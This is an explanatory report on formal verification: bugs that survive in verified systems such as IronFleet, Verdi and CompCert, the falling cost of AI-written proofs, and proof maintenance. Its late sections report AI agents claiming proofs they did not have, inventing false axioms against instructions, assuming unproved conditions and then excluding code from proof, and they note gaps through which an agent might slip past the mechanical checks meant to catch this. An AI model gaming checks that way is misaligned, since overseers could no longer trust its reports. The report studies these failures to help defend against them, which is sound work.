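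| System | Specifications and checks | Verification tools | Connecting code | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The connecting code passes data between the verified program and the operating system. Verdi's version assumed that a single read from the network would return a client's whole request. Networks often deliver a request in pieces, which crashed the server. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In Chapar, a server that received the same update twice applied it twice, which could replace a new value with an old one. The proofs were valid, but they assumed network and disk behavior that real systems don't guarantee.

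IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once. The program did so anyway, but it still passed verification after Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this behavior. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider it a bug, because their definition of consistency didn't include this requirement.

The most alarming bug was in IronFleet's build tool. If the theorem prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary, with no errors, and then a message about the crash. The build tool stopped reading after the summary, so after a crash it would accept any program, including one that asserted that false was true. The team discovered this because the prover was crashing, as a 64-bit program had been packaged with 32-bit libraries.

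Faults like these are fairly easy to find once somebody looks. The specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines, and the team built automatic tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Bugs in the verification tools

Other researchers have fuzzed the tools themselves, running them on large numbers of random inputs. In *Testing static analyzers with randomly generated programs*, Cuoq, Monate and colleagues tested Frama-C, a platform for analysing C code, on random programs generated by Csmith. They found and fixed fifty bugs. Some were in the part that reads the program, but others were in the analyses, including the one that works out which values a variable can take. Frama-C may have had more bugs that the tests missed. Frama-C's *Csmith testing* (2012) acknowledges that Csmith doesn't write specifications, so the campaign barely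 tested how Frama-C handles them.

Donaldson and his colleagues tested commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers use to confirm that a circuit does the same thing as a program. Their tool, Equifuzz, disguises a trivial design as a complicated one. The two designs are equivalent by construction, so a checker that reports a difference is wrong. This failure to prove something true is called a completeness bug, and it mostly wastes engineers' time. But the checker's report often includes the incorrect value it computed for the design. The researchers could then run the checker to see if it would prove that the design produces that value, and sometimes it did. Proving something false is a soundness bug, which could lead a company to manufacture a faulty chip. The vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs.

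Researchers have also fuzzed the verifier and compiler of Dafny, the language Amazon used for its authorization engine. Donaldson considers bugs in such a compiler especially insidious, because engineers can review and verify the source code and still run a program that behaves differently. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) lists faults that a fuzzer found in another verifier, VerCors. A verifier crash is usually harmless because it produces no proof, but IronFleet's build tool shows that this depends on how the surrounding software handles the crash.

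Verifying the checker itself removes much of the problem. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for proofs that accompany small programs loaded into the Linux kernel. Its developers fuzzed a comparable unverified checker and found five bugs. In three cases, a malformed proof could make that checker read from an invalid address inside the kernel, and the shortest such proof was 180 bytes. Keel's proof covers every input, so fuzzing Keel tests only the proof's assumptions, such as that a real compiler treats the C code as the formal model does.

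How much do soundness bugs matter in practice? Donaldson isn't fully convinced that they are dangerous. One reason for doubt is that a program bug and a verifier bug have to coincide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one function in ten contains a serious mistake and that the verifier wrongly accepts one faulty function in a thousand. Then

1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

so one function in ten thousand would be both faulty and verified. The calculation assumes that the two kinds of mistake are independent. It would be too optimistic for an AI prover that makes thousands of attempts and stops at the first one the verifier accepts.

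### Timing attacks and seL4

A fault can also lie in the hardware. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, an attack that works on most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor cancels the results, but the cancelled instructions may already have moved data into the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can work out which data was moved by timing later reads.

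Such an attack on seL4 wouldn't contradict its confidentiality theorem, which doesn't cover timing. The developers publish this limitation, whereas Verdi's users had no warning about partial network reads. A cautious seL4 user can therefore plan around it, for example by using separate machines for programs that must not have access to each other's data.

### How well the pattern holds up

The faults clustered outside the proofs even though the researchers deliberately searched the parts the proofs covered, so where they looked is unlikely to explain the pattern. Csmith targeted the optimisations that CompCert's proof covers, and Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on a search that included protocol bugs. Of the three systems they studied, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and was the only one with no bugs in its connecting code.

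The pattern is partly true by definition. If a proof is valid, the code can't violate the theorem, so any fault must lie elsewhere. But the proofs might not have been valid. IronFleet's build tool could have let a broken protocol through, though the researchers found no sign that it had.

One Verdi bug was in a function generated automatically from verified code. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server used this function to collect the missing entries for it. The function called itself once for each entry until it ran out of memory and crashed. Its logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use. A lagging server could have brought down the others one after another. Verified code can therefore have serious bugs, though it seldom has bugs of the kind the theorem rules out.

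Bug hunts also can't show how many faults remain. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) gets closer to this by starting from 89 known vulnerabilities. It tests a limited form of model checking that examines one piece of a program at a time, up to a chosen number of passes through each loop. The method exposed 66 of the vulnerabilities. It exposed another eight only after the researchers relaxed assumptions that had kept the checking manageable, either by raising a limit or by including more of the surrounding code. It missed the remaining 15.

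Specification errors also occur in AI-written software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports an encryption routine whose proofs all succeeded even though it was wrong at its larger settings.

These results don't show that verification is the best use of a budget. Jones (2017) objected in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list about system safety, that a fair comparison would give other techniques the same resources. Nobody ran that comparison here. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports for four unverified systems, but they warn against comparing the counts because those systems were larger and had many more features and far more users.

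### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that proof could never guarantee how a program would perform, even in theory. Mathematicians can prove things about algorithms because algorithms are abstract, but a running program is a physical process, and people learn about physical processes through observation, which always leaves some doubt.

He was attacking a claim that leading researchers had made. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise quotes Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, as holding that one could in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text.

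Fetzer's article drew many angry letters and a few good replies. Bevier, Smith and Young granted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart. They thought the difference was small enough to ignore, and that anyone who rejected circuit models on this ground would have to reject physics as well. The same applies to bridges. When an engineer calculates that a bridge will carry 40 tonnes, the result is about idealised steel. The real steel may have a crack in it, but the calculation is still worth doing.

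Barwise agreed that verification is applied mathematics and added that its models are better than most, because people built the computers and know how they work. His argument is more convincing for a processor running one program than for a network of servers. CompCert's processor model had one small gap that caused two bugs, while the assumptions about networks and disks in Verdi and Chapar failed repeatedly.

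*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) lists the ways a verified program can still fail. The machine may break, its manual may describe it wrongly, the compiler or the verifier may have a bug, and the specification may not capture what the customer wanted. The later studies found each of these problems, or a closely related one, except for broken machines.

McCarthy also distinguished two kinds of specification, using the example of a program that helps control landings at an airport. One requirement might be that the program clears an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program does this is a purely mathematical question. Another requirement is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots who follow instructions. McCarthy thought people could prove this only within a mathematical theory of how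 pilots and aircraft behave.

Fetzer was right that a proof can't provide certainty about a machine. But his argument applies equally to every program, so it doesn't help anyone decide which proofs are worth having.

### How much of the risk a proof can remove

A better guide is the share of the risk that comes from faults the proof would rule out. If that share is s, then at best

harm after the proof = (1 − s) × harm before it

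The bug reports that Fonseca and colleagues collected allow a rough estimate for distributed systems. They leave out minor bugs, and of the 555 that remain, 12 were in the protocols, 230 in the code that stores data on each machine, and 160 in management tools. Eliminating every protocol bug would remove

12 / 555 ≈ 2%

of the total. Eliminating the storage bugs as well would remove 242 of the 555, or about 44%. These are counts of bugs, and a protocol bug can damage every copy of the data at once, so its share of the harm could be much larger than 2%. Still, the researchers who verified these protocols seem to have chosen the part that was hardest to get right in theory, while most of the reported bugs were in more mundane code.

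CompCert did better because translating programs correctly is nearly all a compiler has to do. Much of the software AI writes should resemble CompCert in this respect. For example, if a language model writes a routine that decompresses files, most of the danger is that the routine will mishandle some input, and a proof can address that directly.

For the software that runs a language model, s depends on the harm in question. It could be high for leaks of one customer's data to another, if the proof also covers the connecting code and the timing of operations. It is zero for harmful advice from the model, because a server that works correctly still delivers that advice.

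## What proofs cost before AI and in the first experiments with AI

A proof can remove much of the risk from a program and still be a bad buy. Kleppmann argues that this has been the usual situation, because for most systems the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of the proof techniques that would eliminate them. Intel faced the same comparison between the expected saving and the price. With the price split into its parts, verification pays when

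s × L > S + P + U

L is the loss the owner can expect from bugs over the software's life, and s is the share of that loss a proof would remove. S is the cost of writing and reviewing the specification, and P is the cost of the proof. U is the cost of proof maintenance, or repairing the proofs after the code, the specification or the tools change. So far, AI has reduced P the most.

### Two older proofs, priced by the line

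*Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats the usual figure of about 20 person-years for the original seL4 proof. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the first verified version of CompCert at about three person-years, spread over five years. The comparison of the two projects below assumes that a specialist costs an employer $200,000 a year.

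| | seL4 | CompCert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,000 lines of Rocq |
| Total size in the proof assistant | 200,000 lines | 42,000 lines |
| Effort | 20 person-years | 3 person-years |
| Assumed cost | $4 million | $600,000 |
| Cost per line of verified code | $460 | $100 |
| Cost per line in the proof assistant | $20 | $14 |

A line in the proof assistant cost roughly the same in seL4 and CompCert. seL4 cost more per line of verified code mainly because it needed 23 lines of Isabelle for every line of C, whereas CompCert needed 7 lines of Rocq, including the compiler itself, for every line of compiler.

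The quadratic growth that Heiser describes limits how far cheap proof can reach. Donaldson cites a study that suggests the same pattern for proof size in seL4 and other large proof developments. If it holds, proving a statement of size n costs

P = a × n²

where a depends on the price of a line of proof. Suppose AI makes each line a hundred times cheaper. The same budget then covers a statement only ten times as large, because 10² = 100. Cheap proof therefore does much more for small components than for very large ones, unless engineers can divide the large ones into independent pieces.

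Maintaining the proof was expensive too. The seL4 team added one feature, reply capabilities, which let a program answer a message it has received. Re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or $200,000 on the same assumption. Twenty such features would cost as much as the original proof. Donaldson recalls that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this problem in 1979. They thought a fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program that stayed the same, but real programs change, and they saw no reason why a changed program should be easier to verify than the original.

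The brittleness of SMT proofs adds to the upkeep and has delayed deployments of Amazon's authorization engine. A formula about every possible number has infinitely many instances, and the solver uses heuristics to choose which ones to try. Those choices depend on the exact form of the formula, so renaming a variable or reordering two statements can make a proof fail. According to Donaldson, Amazon has identified this instability as one obstacle to wider use of Dafny.

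### Proofs for a few hundred dollars

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports the cheapest well-documented result so far. Their system, CryptoProver, wrote a new proof for curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that does the elliptic-curve arithmetic behind some of Signal's encryption. The proof covers only this library, not the Signal protocol.

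The researchers gave CryptoProver the code, a contract (preconditions and postconditions) for each public function, and a trusted library of definitions and facts about the arithmetic. CryptoProver then worked through the modules in an order that the researchers had chosen:

1. A control program gives an AI agent one module, a list of the statements that still need proof, and notes from earlier attempts.
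2. The agent looks for useful facts that are already available, then writes intermediate specifications and proofs.
3. The control program runs the Verus verifier and eight further checks, which catch cheats such as weakening the specification.
4. If anything fails, the agent gets the results and tries again. If it stays stuck, the control program moves on and can return later with a larger budget.

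Each attempt starts in a fresh session because agents did worse as their sessions grew longer. With Claude Fable 5, the job took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. Claude Opus 4.8 also finished it, but took 62.3 hours and cost $856.55.

The agent's proof used about half as many lines as the earlier human proof, and 108 of its 196 proof functions had no counterpart in the human one, so the agent doesn't seem to have simply reproduced it.

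The team also ran Claude Fable 5 on the same task without the control program, the special search tools or the checks. That run cost $1,117.17 and stopped after 7.42 hours with seven errors remaining, so the low price depended partly on the engineering around the model. The researchers developed that engineering on this same library, where an early version ran for 52 hours and cost $1,452. They warn that CryptoProver may therefore do worse on unfamiliar code.

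By comparison, the people who first verified the library described their work as a focused effort by three people over five months. If all three worked full time, that was 15 person-months:

1.25 person-years × $200,000 = $250,000

That is more than 500 times CryptoProver's bill, but Sun and colleagues say the two efforts aren't directly comparable. The five months are calendar time rather than hours worked, and the $467 doesn't include the work people had already done to prepare the contracts, definitions and proof order. Two of the researchers also belong to &Truth, a start-up hoping to verify software with AI.

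For a smaller job, the team then wrote and checked a formal version of the published standard for the ChaCha20 cipher, and CryptoProver proved that an existing Rust implementation met it. The proof took 15 minutes and cost $4.14 in model fees. It covers the portable version of the code but not the versions tuned for particular processors. With a fee this small, nearly all the cost is the researchers' time on the specification.

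Microsoft's figures cover much more code. Ho and colleagues estimate that verifying SymCrypt's Rust code from scratch costs "a few dollars per line" on average, with large differences between algorithms and models. If "a few" means three, the whole project would cost

16,680 lines × $3 = about $50,000

Prices are also falling quickly. On seven hard proofs that would each have taken a person hours, Claude Opus 5 was about 2.8 times faster and 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.8. It was the only one of three models to finish all seven, each in a single session.

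When proofs take less work, a team may decide to prove different things. One part of ML-KEM, the key-agreement method, fills an array with 256 random values by drawing numbers from 0 to 4,095 and discarding any that are 3,329 or larger. Nothing obvious stops it from drawing unusable numbers forever, so the easy theorem is that if the program finishes, its answer is correct.

Ho and colleagues wanted to prove that the program always finishes. The step that generates the random stream never sends two different states to the same result, so the stream must eventually return to its starting state. That state contains 43 groups of three zero bytes. Each group supplies two zeros, which the program accepts, so three full cycles supply at least 258 acceptable values, enough to fill the array. The cycle is astronomically long, so the argument gives no useful limit on running time, but it closes the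 gap in the theorem. An AI agent wrote the 1,400-line proof in under an hour.

Not everyone can send confidential code to an AI company, so Zhang and colleagues trained AutoReal-Prover, a small model that a company can run on its own computers. It reproved 341 of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, or 51.67%. An earlier study using GPT-4 reached 27.06%, but on a different set of 340 theorems, so the two rates don't show how much better the newer method is.

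AutoReal-Prover was helped by training on other seL4 proofs and by receiving, for each theorem, the exact statement and the relevant definitions and earlier results. Finding those earlier results is a large part of verifying a new system. The theorems it couldn't prove may also have taken people much longer than the ones it could, so the 51.67% it proved may represent far less than half of the work.

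### Projects measured in weeks

In a larger test, CompCert4Lean, one expert directed AI agents that moved the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, then other agents compared the translations with the originals and fixed mistakes. Agents rebuilt the proofs only after this check, and they completed all 4,908 proof obligations on the project's list.

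The expert mostly managed the work. Of 1,071 substantive messages, 951 were about things like assigning tasks and scheduling reviews, and only three gave technical direction. Six weeks of the expert's time costs about $23,000 at the assumed rate. Wang and colleagues don't give a price for the AI, but they recorded 83.5 billion tokens, most of them text the models had already processed, which can be billed at a discount. At an illustrative average of 50 cents per million tokens, the AI would cost about $42,000, more than the expert's time.

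The six weeks were spent on a port, so they aren't directly comparable to the three person-years. CompCert's designers had already decided how to structure the compiler and what to prove about it, and the agents could consult a finished proof of every major result. There is also no proof that the Lean definitions match the Rocq ones, only evidence from reviews and tests. In those tests, the two compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs at every stage compared.

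In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a more ambitious project, AlphaProof Code, which verified libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption protocol. The team worked on the compiled program for ARM processors, so it didn't have to trust the compiler. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how agents first wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the relevant behaviour of Linux. People and agents then specified the protocol's security properties, and agents proved that the machine code had these properties.

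The result is about 6.5 million lines of Lean. In ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), DeepMind's researchers say the work took four weeks and was the first for a widely deployed protocol of this kind. As a test, they put two already fixed bugs back into the code, and the system proved that each faulty version was insecure.

We can't work out the project's cost from the four weeks alone. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, citing Ars Technica, reports that DeepMind hasn't disclosed a figure, and the accounts don't give the size of the team. It adds that Signal's earlier work on verifying parts of its code sped up the analysis. Libnanews' *Signal* explains that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic components are correct, representing each by a contract. Microsoft and CryptoProver have been verifying components of that kind, so the projects could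 eventually be combined, although they use different tools and definitions.

### Why the ratios overstate the saving

On these figures, seL4's $460 a line is about 150 times Microsoft's assumed $3, but that does not mean AI has made proof 150 times cheaper.

The seL4 figure is the cost of human labor, while Microsoft's estimate covers only the AI and leaves out the researchers who built the tools and reviewed the specifications. Their additions to Aeneas, which translates Rust into Lean, include 29,000 lines of Lean that make the agents' proofs easier. seL4's 20 person-years included work on frameworks and libraries as well as proofs about the kernel.

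The code is different too. seL4 is written in C and manipulates memory directly, so its proofs must track which parts of the kernel can change which data. Rust's rules prevent much of this interference between parts of a program, and Aeneas can translate a Rust program into mathematical functions with no memory to reason about. Some of the saving therefore comes from choosing a language that makes verification easier. A cryptographic routine also has a published standard, whereas the seL4 team had to design its own specification.

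A project to verify part of the compiler for Move, a language for blockchain programs, gives a more sober comparison. The part in question is the borrow checker, which rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The Lean FRO (2026) reports that the job took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it. At about 22 working days a month, that is

110 to 132 days ÷ 27 days = 4 to 5 times faster

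The estimate is a guess about work nobody did, but it compares one whole project with another. The ratio of 500 compares the cost of using a model with people's salaries, while the ratio of 4 or 5 includes the time people spent directing the AI and deciding what to prove. A company that pays for both the model and the people would be wise to budget with a ratio closer to 4 or 5.

### What remains when proof is nearly free

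There is a simple reason why a huge fall in the price of proof produces a smaller fall in the price of verification. Let q be the proof's share of the old total cost. If proof becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, then

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − q) + q / k

As k grows, the last term disappears but 1 − q stays. That remainder is the floor.

| Proof's share of the old cost | New total if proof is 10 times cheaper | New total if proof is free |
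|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 75% | 32.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |

Even if proof used to account for 90% of the cost, making it free would reduce the total at most tenfold. Any further saving has to come from the specification, its review or the upkeep.

CompCert4Lean has already come close to such a floor. About 59% of its recorded tokens went on reviewing and repairing the translated definitions and theorem statements, and about 27% on rebuilding the proofs. Even if the proofs had required no tokens, the project would still have used about 73% of its total. These percentages measure the AI's work, not the project's total cost, and some of the reviewing may have been unnecessary. The agents completed eleven broad rounds of review, but the last mistake whose repair had far-reaching effects turned up in the third round. But nobody could have known that at the time, and a mistake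 in a shared definition can invalidate thousands of lines of proof.

DeepMind's researchers had the same experience. They wrote in their paper, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and they put most of their effort into specifications.

Libnanews puts the specifications and the description of the machine at about 26,000 lines, all of which has to be right for the proof to mean anything. Suppose an expert can review 100 such lines a day, which is an invented rate. With 220 working days in a year, one careful reading would take

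26,000 / 100 = 260 days, or about 1.2 person-years

and cost around $240,000. Several people could share the work and finish within weeks, but the cost would be the same. Part of this is a one-off expense, because other projects could reuse the description of an ARM processor. The description of Signal's protocol has no such use outside programs that implement the protocol.

Microsoft's core specifications are much shorter, at 2,827 lines. At the same rate, reading them would take 28 days and cost about $26,000, or $1.54 for each line of Rust. That is roughly half the cost of the proofs, if "a few dollars" a line means three. Reading the main theorem statements would add to the review cost. Proof and review already cost similar amounts here, and the cost of proof is falling much faster.

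AI can also lower the floor, since agents did most of the reviewing in CompCert4Lean and help draft Microsoft's specifications. But DeepMind still had human experts review every specification. A company that skips this human review saves money but accepts a larger risk that the proof is about the wrong thing. In the cost rule, skipping it lowers both S and s.

The floor doesn't prevent cheap proof from making many more projects worthwhile. Take a component with 5,000 lines of code, and assume that a proof would remove half the expected loss from its bugs. At seL4's price, the proof costs $2.3 million, so it pays only if the expected loss is above $4.6 million. Now let the proof cost $3 a line and allow $50,000 for specification and review:

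5,000 × $3 + $50,000 = $65,000

Ignoring upkeep, verification then pays for itself once the expected loss exceeds $130,000. Far more companies own software with that much at stake, so the old requirement that failure be expensive is considerably weaker. But specification and review make up more than three-quarters of the new cost, so even cheaper proofs would make little further difference to this company.

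### Keeping proofs up to date

*please measure verification burden*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates the cost of verifying something once from the cost of doing so repeatedly. The distinction matters a great deal for software that changes every week. If a program goes through m changes and each costs u to re-verify, then

U = m × u

A proof that costs $500 to write and $500 to repair after every change would cost $26,500 over a year of weekly changes.

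Proofs often need repair because they depend on details that don't matter. Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* distinguishes the fundamental properties needed to prove a program correct from accidental ones, which reflect how somebody happened to write the code. A proof that mixes the two breaks when the code's structure changes, even if its behaviour doesn't. Galois suggests tools that find the smallest part of the proof affected by a change and search for a repair there.

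AI should be well suited to repairing proofs. The old proof usually shows what the argument was, and the checker reports where it now fails. Donaldson sees growing evidence that language models are good at this kind of repair. He also suggests that an agent could watch for proofs that break after a tool update and try different settings or hints until they pass again. If agents can keep proofs up to date as the code changes, the old objection from DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis becomes much weaker.

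During an early run of CryptoProver, the agent's changes broke five proofs in other parts of the library. Encouragingly, a later session repaired all five in about 12 minutes for $4, though the breakages were small and the software's behaviour hadn't changed.

CompCert4Lean provides a harder test because agents also had to change the program. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of active working time to make CompCert produce faster programs without losing the correctness proof. They ran the experiment once each on the Lean and Rocq versions. Changing a compiler can affect many proofs, so improving a verified one was slow, specialised work in the past.

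In Lean, the agent produced 106 variants of the compiler that passed a complete build with all their proofs. The best one reduced the running time of a set of test programs by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert. In Rocq, the agent completed 40 variants and reduced the running time by 2.3%. There was only one run on each version, so the comparison is weak evidence about which proof assistant is better for agents. But in both runs, the agent changed a large verified program and restored its proof within a day of working time, whereas seL4's reply capabilities took a person-year to re-verify. The agent's task was easier than adding a new kernel feature because the compiler's goal stayed fixed.

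Routine upkeep doesn't always need a specialist either. Cryspen, a verification company, helped Signal prove properties of part of its newer code for resisting quantum computers. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* reports that the proofs run automatically whenever somebody changes the code, and that Signal's own engineers can maintain and extend them as part of their normal work. However, Cryspen sells this kind of service, and the proofs cover only the core of the new code.

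Nobody has yet measured the cost of maintaining AI-written proofs for years. Sun and colleagues call the maintainability of their proofs a pressing open question. Agents' proofs for SymCrypt are longer than human ones, although Ho and colleagues report that agents also spare them much of the tedious repair work. Length and untidiness may not matter if an agent can always replace a broken proof for a few dollars, but they would matter if the agent failed and a person had to find out why.

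Repair is also only part of maintenance. When engineers speed up a routine, its specification stays the same and an agent can work on the proof alone. When they add a feature, somebody has to decide what the new behaviour should be, write it down and review it. That part of the minimum effort recurs with every feature, however little work the proofs take.

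## Errors that survive when AI writes the proofs

AI provers make many false claims before they make a true one, and agents have sometimes reported proofs they didn't have. People can still use these systems because the proof kernel rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether a person or an AI suggested it.

A wrong guess therefore wastes only time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in fifty succeeds and each costs 20 cents. A proof then takes fifty attempts and costs $10 on average. If people had to judge the attempts, they would face 49 plausible wrong arguments for every right one, and they would probably accept a wrong one eventually.

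Persistence has a drawback if the checker has a bug. If each attempt to prove a false statement has a probability f of getting through because of the bug, the probability that at least one of n attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a false proof past the checker, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100,000 attempts succeeds is about 63%. A small kernel like Lean's helps because people can examine it closely. Verus and Dafny rely on SMT solvers, which are far larger programs.

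In the failures below, however, the agents proved something other than what people wanted or assumed the part they couldn't prove, neither of which requires a bug in the checker.

### Invented axioms

Sun and colleagues tested an early version of CryptoProver on an elliptic-curve library that people had already verified. They replaced each human proof with a placeholder that makes Verus accept a claim without proof, which left 1,178 claims to prove. The agent eventually reported success on 97.1% of the formulas that Verus checks for the library.

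The researchers then audited the whole library by hand. Eleven "proofs" rested on axioms the agent had invented, and ten of those axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs worked on their own but broke proofs in other modules.

Eleven out of 1,178 is under 1%, but a false axiom can do much more damage than that suggests. One of the invented axioms had no preconditions and claimed that any string of bytes s was the compressed form of any point P on the curve:

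s = compress(P)

Applying this axiom to two different strings, s₁ and s₂, and the same point P gives s₁ = compress(P) = s₂, a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a module that used the axiom could "prove" its code correct whatever the code did.

The agent could do the work properly. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all eleven properties for $45. Every invention the researchers traced came from a long session, in which the agent kept rereading its own growing record. The agent added axioms and broke other modules, although its instructions prohibited both. A program enforced only one rule, that the specification under proof must not change, and that rule held through all 451 rounds.

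*The Prover Is the Judge* describes similar behaviour in Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for proof. An agent couldn't prove some conditions in its code for ML-KEM, so it made the prover assume them and reported success. After a human reviewer noticed, new instructions banned such assumptions. The agent then marked many pieces of code as outside the proof. An automated check couldn't forbid all such exclusions, because code that communicates over the network has a legitimate reason to be excluded.

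A proof can rest on assumptions even when the agent that wrote it hasn't cheated. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) had Claude write a Verus specification and proof for a doubly linked list, in which each item points to both its neighbours. Together they cut the assumptions from 75 to 11, but neither the researchers nor Claude could remove the rest. Verus still reported "0 errors", and somebody who saw only that result would not know about the remaining assumptions, which the researchers disclose.

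### Theorems that said too little

The agents that moved CompCert from Rocq to Lean began with its theorem statements. The first audit by Wang and colleagues found that 1,091 statements had turned into True, which holds whatever the compiler does. The files had built without errors, and Lean would have accepted a one-word proof of each of these statements. For comparison, the finished project had 4,908 proof obligations.

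Other translation mistakes made statements false, and these were easier to catch. Under one faulty definition, widening 1.0 to a more precise format and then converting it to an integer gave 0. Agents trying to prove the related theorems found this counterexample, and Lean checked it. Honest attempts to prove a false statement fail, and somebody eventually asks why, but a statement that is too weak can be proved without giving anyone a reason to look for the mistake.

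The same problem can distort a success rate. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method for generating Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples on a set of 164 small programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. In those samples, Dafny had checked things like whether the program would finish, but not whether its answer was right in general.

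Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. The researchers warn against treating the remaining 98.1% as meaningless, because a postcondition can state a requirement directly. The original method was also never claimed to prove general correctness. Its prompt used example outputs, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Reading 99.1% as the share of correct programs would be a mistake.

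The team's own system requires a postcondition that refers to the specification. Even so, 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, although the tests don't show why each program failed. In an example from the paper, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only a number that is at least zero. The program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

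### A key with two fields swapped

The Ada/SPARK project also produced a mistake that didn't involve any cheating. SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, makes its encryption keys by joining four pieces of data and hashing the result. The standard requires this order:

HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)

The agent wrote

HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

Every proof succeeded, because the proofs checked for run-time errors such as overflow and no specification covered the order of the fields. The opening exchange with another computer also appeared to work, since it depended only on H. But the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

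If the agent had instead tested its program against a server it had written with the same mistake, both sides would have derived the same wrong key and the test would have passed. *The Prover Is the Judge* gives a similar warning about tests that an agent writes for its own code. A specification of the key derivation would have helped only if whoever wrote it had read the standard correctly.

### Frozen specifications and axiom checks

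Freezing the specification stops an agent from weakening it to make the proof easier. CryptoProver compares the specification byte by byte with a copy the agent can't change. The agent can still write its own specifications for intermediate steps. If one of these is too weak, it won't be enough to prove that the code meets the frozen specification, so people don't have to trust the ones the agent writes.

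Freezing theorem statements also preserves any mistakes in them. If Wang and colleagues had frozen theirs before the first audit, they would have kept 1,091 statements that consisted only of `True`.

Lean can also list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by earlier results. Wang and colleagues checked 75,348 declarations this way and found only Lean's three standard axioms. This check catches invented axioms, but not assumptions written into a theorem as preconditions. For example, "if this program is correct, then this program is correct" can be proved without any special axiom. Someone therefore also has to read the theorem's preconditions.

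### Checks in place of instructions

After the failed run, Sun and colleagues stopped relying on instructions alone. They added CryptoProver's eight mechanical checks, which they call gates.

| What the gate examines | When the round fails |
|---|---|
| Placeholders | The number of unproved claims hasn't fallen |
| Axioms | A new axiom has appeared |
| Specification | Any byte has changed |
| Neighbouring modules | The surrounding module or an edited file no longer verifies |
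| Checking tools | The agent has changed them |
| Version history | The agent has run a command that could retrieve the old human proof |
| Frozen files | The agent has edited one |
| Other ways to skip a proof | Their number has risen |

The gates are simple programs, and a determined agent might find gaps in them. The last one compares totals, for example, so if the files already contained one legitimate instruction to skip a proof, an agent could delete it and add another elsewhere. The version-history gate looks for particular commands, so a different command might get past it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gates block only the kinds of cheating they anticipated. For the main experiment, they also removed the old proofs from the machine, which is safer than trying to detect every way of reading them.

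### Second opinions and planted bugs

A second AI can look for problems that are hard to express as a simple check. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) describes giving GPT-5.6 Sol the original statement and the finished file, and asking whether the proof establishes the statement. The reviewer in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) starts without seeing the first agent's conversation. It must compile the proof itself and return a digital fingerprint of the file, which ties its approval to that exact version.

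A fresh reviewer is less likely to adopt the first agent's excuses, but both may misread a standard in the same way. Two faults in CompCert4Lean survived all eleven rounds of review and reached the final stage of proof work. They came to light because they made statements false, whereas a statement that was slightly too weak could have passed both the reviews and the proof.

Engineers can test for a weak specification more directly by putting a known bug back into the code. If the proof still succeeds, the specification must allow the bug. Google DeepMind ran this kind of test with two old Signal bugs.

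Wang and colleagues planted errors in their translated compiler to test their comparison with the original. The comparison caught every error in a compiler pass that they tried, but one weakened optimisation showed up in only 27 of 180 test programs. If they had used ten such programs chosen at random, the chance of missing it would have been about

(1 − 27/180)¹⁰ = 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

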